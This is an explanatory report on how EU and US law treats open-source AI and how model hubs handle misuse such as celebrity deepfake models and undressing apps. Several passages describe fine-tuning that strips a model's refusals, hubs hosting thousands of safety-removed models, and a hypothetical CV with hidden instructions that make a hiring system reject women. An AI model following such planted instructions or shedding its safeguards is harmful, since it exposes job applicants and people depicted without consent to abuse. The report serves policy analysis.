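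It is hard to say how much of this money has reached AI projects, because a grant to Python helps nearly all of them without appearing in their accounts. Direct support more often comes from a company with a stake in the software. For example, Hugging Face hired Trail of Bits to audit version 5 of Gradio, its library for building web interfaces to AI models, and published the findings in October 2024. Companies do not have the same reason to pay for an audit of a small model-loading library whose maintainers they have no connection to. AI companies also fund older projects, as Anthropic did with its gift to Apache.

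The European Commission announced the EU's plan in June 2026 in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). OSI reports that the new Maintenance Instrument will fund the "maintenance and security upkeep of essential components". The Commission also intends to list critical open-source components to guide its spending, and it will measure success partly by the share of listed components that receive active support. The Commission could do well on this measure by giving many projects a little money, since a small grant and a full-time salary would both count as support.

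The Free Software Foundation Europe's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) points out that the €2 billion has to cover every measure in the strategy. Spread evenly, it comes to about €286 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of the €264 billion the EU spends each year on proprietary software and services. According to Solutions Magazine's *For the first time, open-source software is seen as a lever*, the money is supposed to come from both public and private sources, so the EU's own contribution will be smaller. The comparison with €264 billion is a little unfair, because maintaining a software library costs far less than buying software for a continent. A few million euros a year could still employ dozens of maintainers.

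A more immediate problem is that the money will arrive after manufacturers' duties begin, because the Commission plans to create the instrument under its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The DropTimes' *EU Open Source Strategy Backs Public Code With Procurement and Maintenance Measures* reports that the strategy guarantees no project a share and does not yet have detailed rules on who can apply or how the Commission will choose projects. FSFE lists AI frameworks among the strategy's priorities for development, but this does not guarantee them money for maintenance.

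The Commission also promised to speed up the attestation programmes. OSI had asked it to use them to fund projects, but the strategy does not mention this. If the Commission keeps attestations and funding separate, the volunteers could publish a free attestation and apply for a public grant instead of persuading 500 companies to pay for a document that each hopes to get for free.

Solutions Magazine reports that many experts want the EU to fund only projects that accept maintenance obligations for the whole life of the software. This condition makes sense for a company that would otherwise take the money, publish a program and stop maintaining it. For volunteers, it could turn a two-year grant into an unpaid commitment with no clear end. They would need a contract that pays for the required maintenance and lets them leave after giving notice.

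## How AI law treats open-source models

The CRA covers a model's behaviour only where it affects a product's security, while the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers it directly. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for others, and places separate duties on developers of large models. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four provisions that relieve open-source developers of some of these duties: Articles 2(12), 25(4), 53(2) and 54(6). Their conditions differ, so a developer can qualify for one and not another.

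The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained part, such as the weights of Qwen. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot that runs on Qwen. Software like vLLM or the three volunteers' library is neither on its own, and counts as a tool or component under the act. Any individual or organization that develops a system or a general-purpose model and supplies it under their own name is its provider.

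*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026. It kept Articles 2(12) and 53(2) but changed several related rules.

### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, involve practices banned under Article 5, or have transparency duties under Article 50. This summary follows the text reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

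High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants and those used as safety parts of regulated products. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for systems that rank applicants to 2 December 2027 and for safety parts to 2 August 2028. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider gives it. An open-source program for ranking CVs is therefore high-risk despite its licence. A general assistant like OpenClaw is not high-risk, but an employer who adapts it to rank CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

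The original provider must normally help the new provider with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An open-source developer whose system was originally outside the act probably has no such duty, but could remove the doubt by stating this restriction in the project's documentation.

Article 50 requires chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI, and requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that computers can detect it. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission's final guidelines apply the article to open-source systems but treat open-source components separately. These duties therefore apply to a complete open-source chatbot but not to the three volunteers' library. Providers that had a system on the market before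 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking its output.

Article 5 became more relevant to people who publish image generators on 2 December 2026, when it began banning systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Providers break the ban if the system is meant to produce such material, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Euronews (2026).

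An open-source developer can add a filter that blocks such images, but users can delete it from their copies. The EU legislation does not specify whether deleting a few lines of code is a significant technical modification. Under Recital 12, corrective measures are expected only if they are reasonable for the system, and open-source release is one factor to consider. The recital also lists cleaning the training data as a possible safeguard. This probably suits open releases better than a filter, because a user would have to retrain the model to undo it.

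Many volunteers do not need the exemption, because placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, as under the CRA. That can include supplying it for free. However, the act also covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system directly to an organisation for its first use, and the definition does not mention commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a CV-ranking program online is probably outside the act, but if she installs it for a friend's company in 2028, she may be the provider of a high-risk system.

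### Free components in high-risk systems

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of the models, tools and other components it uses. The agreement sets out the information and technical help that the provider needs. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 25* exempts suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages but does not oblige these suppliers to publish model cards, which describe a model and its limits.

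If a company wants to use the three volunteers' library in a CV-ranking product and sends them a supplier agreement, the volunteers can cite this exemption. The company needs no agreement with them and remains responsible for its product.

The exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of things that need an agreement, and it made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines. A company that builds its CV-ranking product on Qwen therefore seems to need a written agreement with Alibaba, which cannot negotiate with everyone who downloads the model. The Apache licence is in writing, but it does not require Alibaba to provide information or help. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules for models, may recommend voluntary contract terms, but Alibaba would still have to agree to them. Cautious companies may choose a paid model whose developer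 will sign an agreement.

More specialised open models, such as one that only detects objects, are probably exempt. The article does not name them, but it excludes general-purpose models from "components", which would be unnecessary if other models did not count as components.

### What an open model's developer still owes

The EU AI Act's rules for models apply only to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A large model that only transcribes speech does not qualify. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

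A well-funded community project could cross this threshold. A data-centre chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about eight years to perform 10²³ operations, so 100 such chips would take about a month. At $2 per chip per hour, this would cost roughly $140,000.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, but not by pointing to the safeguards it has added.

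Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets four duties for all general-purpose models but exempts open-source ones from two of them. Article 54(6) also exempts open-source models from the duty to appoint a representative in the EU.

| Duty | Open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
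| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The copyright policy must explain how the provider complies with EU copyright law, including how it finds and respects rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The training data summary must be public and follow the AI Office's template. Legislators kept both duties for open-source models because, as the European Commission explains, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the provider complied with copyright law.

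The consultancy inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls the open-source exclusion "largely formal" because of these two duties. This is too harsh on the act as a whole, since the duties apply to general-purpose models and not to most open-source systems and components. It is more accurate for the models themselves, because serious developers usually publish much of the technical information anyway, while an account of the training data is often what they least want to publish. That account may also be the hardest part to write for a volunteer group that collected its data from many sites over two years.

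An open licence does not exempt the provider of a model with systemic risk from any obligations. Meta, for example, reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights it published. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks for as long as the model is in use. The Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model from the market, although nobody can retrieve the copies of published weights that people already have.

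### Licences and money

To count as open source, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or redistribution, and those that require separate permission above a certain number of users. Llama 3.3 does not qualify because the largest companies need Meta's permission to use it. Meta must therefore provide the full documentation, but has until 2 August 2027 because it released the model before August 2025.

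The guidelines are more permissive about safety restrictions. A licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular groups. A provider may also check users' identities before letting them download the model. These permissions are hard to reconcile with another passage, which allows only restrictions on attribution and on the terms of redistribution. A developer can rely on the first permission to ban fraud in the licence, but a long list of vaguely worded bans would be risky.

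Providers lose the relief if they charge for access to the model or its use. This includes offering the model free to academics while charging businesses, or selling support without which the model will not work. It also includes publishing the model only on the provider's own site, behind a payment or alongside paid advertisements. Collecting personal data counts as charging unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security.

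Optional paid services do not count, and neither do premium versions with extra features, as long as the free model remains fully usable. Transactions between microenterprises, the smallest class of company, do not count either. The guidelines' examples do not mention donations. A donation link presumably does not count, but releasing a model only to paying supporters is charging for access.

### When a fine-tune creates a new provider

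Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The European Commission again uses computation as its indicator, and sets the threshold at one third of the amount used to train the original model. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below that threshold.

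Suppose a volunteer adapts an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to answer questions in Frisian. The developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The volunteer trains it three times on 50,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each, or 150 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

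| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The Frisian fine-tune | 150 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The volunteer would have to do about 33,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. At the speed assumed above, one chip would finish the fine-tune in about five hours but would need 19 years to reach the threshold. The estimates need not be exact, because the Commission accepts a margin of error of 30%.

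If the volunteer neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original model took, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is still more than 4,000 times the computation her fine-tune used. If the original model has systemic risk, the substitute threshold is a third of 10²⁵.

A company that trained the same model on another 6 trillion tokens would cross the threshold and become a provider. Its documentation, copyright policy and training summary would have to cover only its own changes and data. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified model did too, and the company would have to notify the Commission and take on the further duties.

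The test is easy to apply, but computation is a poor measure of some changes. With the same five hours of training, someone could remove a model's tendency to refuse requests for scam messages. The Commission's underlying criterion is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, and a court might find that removing refusals meets it. For an ordinary open model, that ruling would achieve little, because the new provider would have to provide a copyright policy and a training summary, neither of which makes scams harder.

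The gap matters more for models with systemic risk. The Commission justifies the threshold on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the risks of such large modifications. This suggests that the provider should foresee the risks of smaller ones, including cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals. A company that publishes the weights of a very capable model would then have to consider, before release, what the model can do without its safety training.

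Volunteers often merge models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. However, the guidelines count the training behind all the merged weights towards the 10²⁵ threshold, so merging two unrelated models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would exceed it, with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵. Most merges combine variants of one original model, and it would make sense to count their shared training only once, but the guidelines do not address this. A hobbyist who merges models outside any commercial activity has little reason to worry.

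A company can also become a model's provider without training the model. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, and a company builds the model into a product for the EU, the company becomes the provider. It would then have to provide a summary of the training data, even though it has never seen that data.

### Enforcement so far

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information and test models itself.

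The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and it expected these to continue and intensify after August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of a Commission FAQ. Outsiders learn little from these discussions because the Commission must protect the confidential information it obtains, so it is difficult to judge how strictly the AI Office reads the open-source conditions.

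Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models can show more easily that they comply, while others must explain their own methods and may receive more requests for information. Writing that explanation may be a burden for a small open-source group, though it needs to cover only the duties that still apply to open-source models.

### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

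The AI Act and the CRA can both apply to a product that contains AI. If a company sells employers a CV-ranking program, built on vLLM and Qwen, to install on their own servers, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to the program from 2 December 2027 and the CRA's main requirements from 11 December 2027.

A high-risk AI system that meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the company's CRA declaration covers them. This rule was already in the CRA, and the Omnibus copied it into the AI Act. The company must still show separately that the system is accurate and that people can oversee it.

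Reporting duties under the CRA and the AI Act can overlap. In 2028, for example, an applicant might hide instructions in a CV that make a hiring program reject every woman who applies. If this counts as an exploited vulnerability, the company has 24 hours to send an early warning under the CRA to its national response team. It may also be a serious incident under the AI Act, whose definition includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The company must report that to a market surveillance authority, usually within 15 days.

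The European Commission began work on guidance about the two laws in November 2025 and showed draft questions and answers to national experts in May 2026. In June it was tentatively aiming to adopt the guidance by the end of the year, according to its minutes of that month's expert group meeting. The minutes mention security requirements, product assessment and incident reporting as subjects, but not whether model weights count as software under the CRA. Until someone settles that, developers of open models can be sure of their position under the other law but not under the CRA.

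The laws also differ in how they treat open source.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the publisher must make public | Source code | Weights, with information on architecture and use |
| Licence terms that ban harmful uses | Unsettled | Acceptable if proportionate |
| An optional paid version | A separate product with full duties | No effect if the free model stays usable |
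| Minimum size | None | About 10²³ operations for a general-purpose model |
| An organisation that supports a project without selling it | Steward, with light duties and no fines | No role of its own |

The AI Act's definition suits models better than the CRA's because it doesn't require deciding what counts as a model's source code. A Qwen model under the Apache licence can qualify as open source even if Alibaba never publishes its training data. The size threshold also exempts most of the small models on Hugging Face, whose treatment under the CRA would depend on its test for commercial activity.

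### The missing steward

Suppose a university, a company and several volunteers train a language model together and ask a foundation to look after it. If the company uploads the model to the foundation's site under its own name, the company is the provider and the foundation is only the host. For joint projects, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, or sometimes the consortium itself. If the foundation coordinates the work and publishes the model in the course of a commercial activity, it is probably the provider and can be fined. The same foundation could support vLLM as a steward under the CRA without risking a fine.

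When a company gives a foundation a model that is already public, the company remains the provider because it first supplied the model in the EU. The foundation may answer users' questions and publish corrections without any defined duty. If the company later closes, it is unclear whether the foundation inherits the duty to keep the copyright policy and training summary up to date.

When legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026, they could have copied in the CRA's steward role, but the only definitions they added were for small and medium-sized companies and for slightly larger ones. A model steward's duties could be much like those in the CRA. It would publish a policy on reporting problems, cooperate with authorities, and pass on what the developers have disclosed about the training data. Authorities would then have someone to contact, and a foundation could accept a jointly developed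 model without risking a fine meant for large AI companies. An organisation that looks after both an inference engine and a model would have similar duties for each.

There are good reasons to hesitate. The AI Act's remaining duties for open models concern the training data, and only the people who trained the model know what they used. A foundation that arrived later could publish their summary but not verify it. The role would also fit models poorly, as it does under the CRA, because developers tend to replace models instead of repairing them. Companies might also use the role to avoid duties by training a model at great expense and then handing it to a friendly foundation that cannot be fined. This would be especially dangerous for models with systemic risk, because a foundation is unlikely to have the staff or computers to evaluate them.

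A narrower role would avoid most of these problems. It could cover only non-profits that host models without systemic risk, and leave the original developer responsible for the training summary. This would help few projects at first, since most foundations look after code and most open models come from companies. It would mainly help joint projects between universities and volunteers, whose members currently have to guess which of them is the provider.

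### The United States

US frontier laws exclude volunteers mainly through size thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Frisian fine-tune would use about one fourteen-millionth of that computation, and the volunteer would not become a frontier developer by building on someone else's model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also aimed at large developers. Congress has not passed a comparable law, and the frontier bills before it concern the most advanced models, though legislators could still change whom they cover. A foundation that hosts vLLM or a small open model has no duties under either state law, but an open licence does not exempt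 a large company that publishes the weights of a frontier model.

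## How volunteer AI communities and model hubs handle misuse

The California and New York laws cover only the largest developers, and the AI Act leaves most hobbyists alone. For most open models, the people who publish them and the hubs that host them therefore decide how to handle misuse.

### How developers see their responsibility

*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) is an early study based on interviews with people involved in an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. The participants often appealed to "Freedom 0", the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. They also tended to regard the technology as neutral and its spread as inevitable, which made refusing to build it seem pointless. The researchers concluded that open development deals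 well with harm caused by faulty code, because outsiders can inspect and correct it, but much less well with people who use working code to hurt others.

Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. According to the summary in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled and could overlook harm elsewhere. Many thought the questions in ethics guidelines were for whoever worked on the system before or after them.

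Each engineer may be right about their own part, yet someone harmed may still have nobody to turn to. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of who is affected by AI supply chains, calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. Every participant can plausibly blame another, and poor records make it hard to find out who could have fixed the problem.

*Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) reports interviews with 13 developers who publish generative models on open platforms. The developers were unsure what to disclose about a model, how to report it, and who should be responsible for each part of the documentation.

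These studies explain how developers reason, but they are too small to show how common each view is. The 2022 interviews also took place before the release of Stable Diffusion, which let people generate realistic images on home computers. Developers who believed then that misuse would be rare or difficult might answer differently now.

### What communities have tried

A model card helps people who want to use the model properly, and a volunteer can write one in perhaps an afternoon. But some cards for models of real people only ask users not to make sexual images and describe no measure to prevent this.

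**Safe defaults** reduce misuse because many users never change them. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a filter that checks generated images for sexual content, according to *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a review of AI art. Anyone who runs the program at home can switch the filter off, but developers who build on the model can reuse it instead of writing their own. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) found that the few image tools on Hugging Face that check their output typically still use this filter.

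Maintainers can also refuse to add a feature. A project that edits photographs could reject a one-click button for removing clothes, and its volunteers could decline to help people who ask for one. Refusing takes no extra work, so it is one of the few safeguards always available to a project with twelve volunteer hours a week. The licence still allows someone else to add the button to a separate copy, but that person then has to maintain the copy and find users for it.

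Safer file formats such as Safetensors protect people who download models by preventing the files from running hidden code, but they don't stop anyone from sharing a model made to generate fake nude images of a schoolteacher.

Gated downloads require users to log in, accept conditions or wait for the author's approval before they get the files. Approval can keep out strangers if somebody reads the requests. For a model with 10,000 requests a month, spending two minutes on each would take 333 hours a month. Most volunteers would have to approve everyone automatically, and fraudsters can accept the conditions like anyone else. Gating may also create legal risk, because the CRA can treat a demand for personal data as commercial activity, and its narrow exceptions arguably do not cover keeping out fraudsters. If weights count as software, a volunteer who collects names and addresses for safety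 could look more commercial than one who collects nothing.

### Licences that forbid misuse

Some communities write limits on use into a model's licence. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that lists forbidden uses. Stable Diffusion's licence forbade spreading nude or violent deepfakes. *Stronger Together* (2023) argues that ethical charters, licences and technical documentation complement one another. A charter sets out a community's values, the licence turns some of them into legal terms, and the documentation explains what the model can safely do.

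An author who wants to enforce a licence's use restrictions has to discover the misuse, identify the user and pay for a lawsuit, possibly in another country. This is unlikely to work against an anonymous scammer. The restrictions have more effect on established companies, which are easier to find and have lawyers who read licences. They also give a hub a clear reason to remove an adapted model that breaks them.

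If a publisher bans fraud in a model's licence, the model is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, which does not allow a licence to exclude any field of use. EU laws have their own definitions. The European Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions for general-purpose models under the AI Act, but the status of such restrictions under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is unsettled.

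Suppose the three volunteers add a sentence to their licence forbidding use of the library for fraud. As individuals who earn nothing from the library, they would still have no duties under the CRA. But a foundation that took the library in could be its steward only if the library still counted as open source. If it did not, the foundation would also lose the exception for non-profits that earn money from open-source software. It could be a manufacturer, with full duties and possible fines, if its activity counted as commercial. A cautious foundation would probably ask the volunteers to delete the sentence before taking the library in.

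The AI Act creates a similar problem for companies that use the library. A company that builds a high-risk system needs no written agreement with the supplier of a free and open-source component, but it may need one if the ban on fraud takes the library out of that category. The Commission tolerates safety restrictions in its guidelines on models, but those guidelines do not cover libraries. The ban could also stop other projects from using the code, because some common open-source licences, including the GPL, prohibit further restrictions. The volunteers would take on these problems to forbid fraud, which is already a crime.

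### What hubs can enforce

A hub can apply a rule to millions of files at once. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and flags suspicious pickle files, which protects people who don't inspect files themselves. A hub can also restrict access to any model, hide it from search results, delete it or close the uploader's account. An author can do some of this for their own model but not for copies that other people upload.

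Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) introduced updated rules for models and other content. The rules prohibit sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, as well as models designed to break into computer systems. These rules are hard to apply consistently. In 2023 404 Media reported that Hugging Face had removed models that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing but had left similar models of Joe Biden online. A company founder decided one of the cases.

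The same problem appeared in October 2026, when Hugging Face removed a model whose name advertised offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that others with similar descriptions remained, including some from the same uploader. One required users to accept conditions before access. The company did not explain why it had removed one and kept the rest. A site with almost three million models cannot review each by hand, but a simple text search would have found these because their names and descriptions stated their purpose.

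Regulators have begun to press hubs directly. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), compares hubs to app stores and calls them "gatekeepers" of powerful models. It found that Australians had downloaded models from Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual abuse material. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms worldwide. The terms now require all account holders to take steps to reduce the risk that people use their models to make such material or pro-terror material. According to SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*, the company must enforce the terms when it learns of a breach or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. The terms also apply to volunteers, most of whom cannot see how people use their models.

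Enforcement of these rules also depends on who owns the hub. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Nvidia promised to keep the platform open and not to require the use of its own hardware. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would let Nvidia control an important distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia can afford far more moderators than Hugging Face could alone, but it also sells the chips on which people run these models, so it earns nothing by making the models harder to get.

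### The deepfake models

Deepfake image models provide the best evidence on how hub rules work. Users can train a small add-on that makes a general image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, depict a particular person, and share it with others. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports a search for such models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a hub that specialises in image generation. The researchers worked from names, tags, descriptions and download counts, and generated no images.

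Researchers found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People downloaded these models almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploaders sometimes applied the tag to people who were not widely known, including a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers then labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models by hand.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
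|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Made to depict an identifiable person | 197 | 1,884 |
| Share | 3.8% | 18.5% |

Women were the subject of 96% of the models that depicted identifiable people. The share was higher for Flux, which came out in August 2024, the same month that uploads to Civitai jumped. By December, 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people.

Civitai's rules at the time banned suggestive images of real people on the site but did not clearly ban models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by illustrating such a model with a clothed picture. Few uploaders stated a sexual purpose openly. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many uploaders hid the purpose to stay within the rules. Download counts cannot confirm this because they don't record what people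 made.

Hugging Face had a stricter rule than Civitai against publishing content without the consent of the people represented. None of the model cards that the researchers examined on Hugging Face mentioned consent, so the 197 models probably broke the rule. Hugging Face had fewer such models than Civitai, but this may be because Civitai attracted people who wanted to make pictures.

A small group uploaded most of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai, which made enforcement look more feasible. Of the 2,804 people who had shared such a model, 1,397 had shared only one. The others averaged more than 23 each, and one person had uploaded 975. Closing a few hundred accounts could have removed a large share of the models. Civitai chose to be stricter about child sexual abuse material. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for producing it, and the researchers found no models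 made to produce photorealistic images of minors.

### What happened after the ban

In 2025 Civitai stopped users from earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. In May it banned models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. Another hub, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported. Payment processors could pressure both sites because the sites needed to take customers' money, so they could not pressure a volunteer who accepts no money in the same way.

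By July 2025, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face in an organised effort. An archive site kept a page for each model, with sample images and links to the new copies. 404 Media found the copies by entering data from two researchers, Wagner and Cetinic, into the archive. Hugging Face removed only some of the models that journalists reported to it, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

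Those 5,000 copies equal about a seventh of the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably made most of the models harder to get. It also moved a well-organised group to Hugging Face, whose rules already prohibited what they were uploading. Comparing the two sites' download figures would not show how much the ban reduced use, because Hugging Face reports downloads over a month and Civitai over a model's lifetime.

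### Tools that run on the hub

Hugging Face also offers Spaces, small web apps that let people use a model in a browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin audited these for the non-profit AI Forensics in June 2026. They collected the most popular Spaces for 14 generative tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed signs of checking the output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. The researchers then tested nine leading image-editing models with one plain request to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven complied.

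The researchers published their own image-editing Spaces to learn what people ask for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the researchers collected 1,081 different requests, which they classified with another model, checking a subset by hand.

| Requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests |
| Sought to undress or sexualise a person in the picture | 83% of the sexual requests |
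| Concerned a minor | 6.7% of the sexual requests |

Women made up 95% of the people users tried to undress or sexualise. The study calls the 73% a lower bound, since the Spaces did not advertise sexual content, but this is uncertain because someone who received an error may have reworded the request and tried again. The researchers deleted exact duplicates but recorded no accounts or addresses, so they could not tell how many people made the requests. They also did not know how many of the photographs showed real people. Even allowing generously for both problems, about 50 requests in one week concerned minors.

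The findings led to political pressure within days. France's high commissioner for children referred them to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French platform for reporting illegal content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face through the Joint Economic Committee (2026) to ask what checks it made before a Space went online. Her letter noted that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards. The company had also reportedly argued that it was technically impossible to filter requests or scan output across the whole platform.

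In August AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce such images, and used it to find capable apps on Hugging Face's Spaces. Testing an app is much easier than inspecting every request that passes through it, so this does not directly contradict the company's claim. But a hub that can test apps can suspend the dangerous ones until their authors add a filter. AI Forensics has not shown how often the prototype would wrongly flag ordinary photo editors, which the hub would need to know before blocking apps automatically.

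### After the download

A hub can switch off a hosted app, such as a Hugging Face Space, because it runs on the hub's machines, but it cannot switch off downloaded models, which work without an internet connection. Anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere under another name, as Civitai's users did.

People can also remove the safeguards that a developer builds into open weights. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. He also reports on Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, which wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

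A hub's decisions still affect how easily people find such models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering finished versions to everyone. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate is much more likely to search for a finished version than to modify a model, so removing that version could stop the teenager even if it does nothing about a criminal gang.

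A model's original developers have influence before anyone downloads it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that AI-generated sexual video online came disproportionately from a few models, including Alibaba's Wan 2.x, and that a few hubs distributed most of their variants. The study estimates tens of model developers and tens of hubs, thousands of people who modify models, and millions of users. A rule aimed at the developers and hubs would need to reach perhaps a hundred organisations, but it would have to apply before a model's release.

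### Is the user responsible?

Many open-source advocates reply that responsibility belongs to the people who deploy or misuse a model. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Companies have made a broader case in a letter urging the US government to support open models instead of restricting them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, signed it with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and more than twenty other companies, according to Fortune (2026).

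The argument is strongest for general tools such as the three volunteers' library, whose developers can neither detect nor prevent misuse. Making them responsible for it would mainly lead some of them to stop publishing.

The case for excusing the uploader is much weaker when a model was trained to depict one woman without her consent. The uploader chose her, collected her pictures and published the model under her name. The person who later makes a sexual image with it is responsible for that image, but the uploader's part is neither accidental nor remote. Most uploaders of such models are volunteers too, so being unpaid cannot determine who is excused.

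If responsibility belongs to whoever deploys a model, then on Hugging Face Spaces it extends to both the app's developer and the company. A developer who puts an undressing tool online has deployed it, and Hugging Face supplies the computer on which it runs. Although Hugging Face did not write the app, it can stop hosting it.

Models with their safeguards removed are harder to judge. Security researchers use them to test defences, and some people use them because they dislike refusals. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". The uploader's description may be a hub's most practical guide, because a general model without refusals has many uses, whereas an uploader who advertises one for writing ransomware has stated its purpose.

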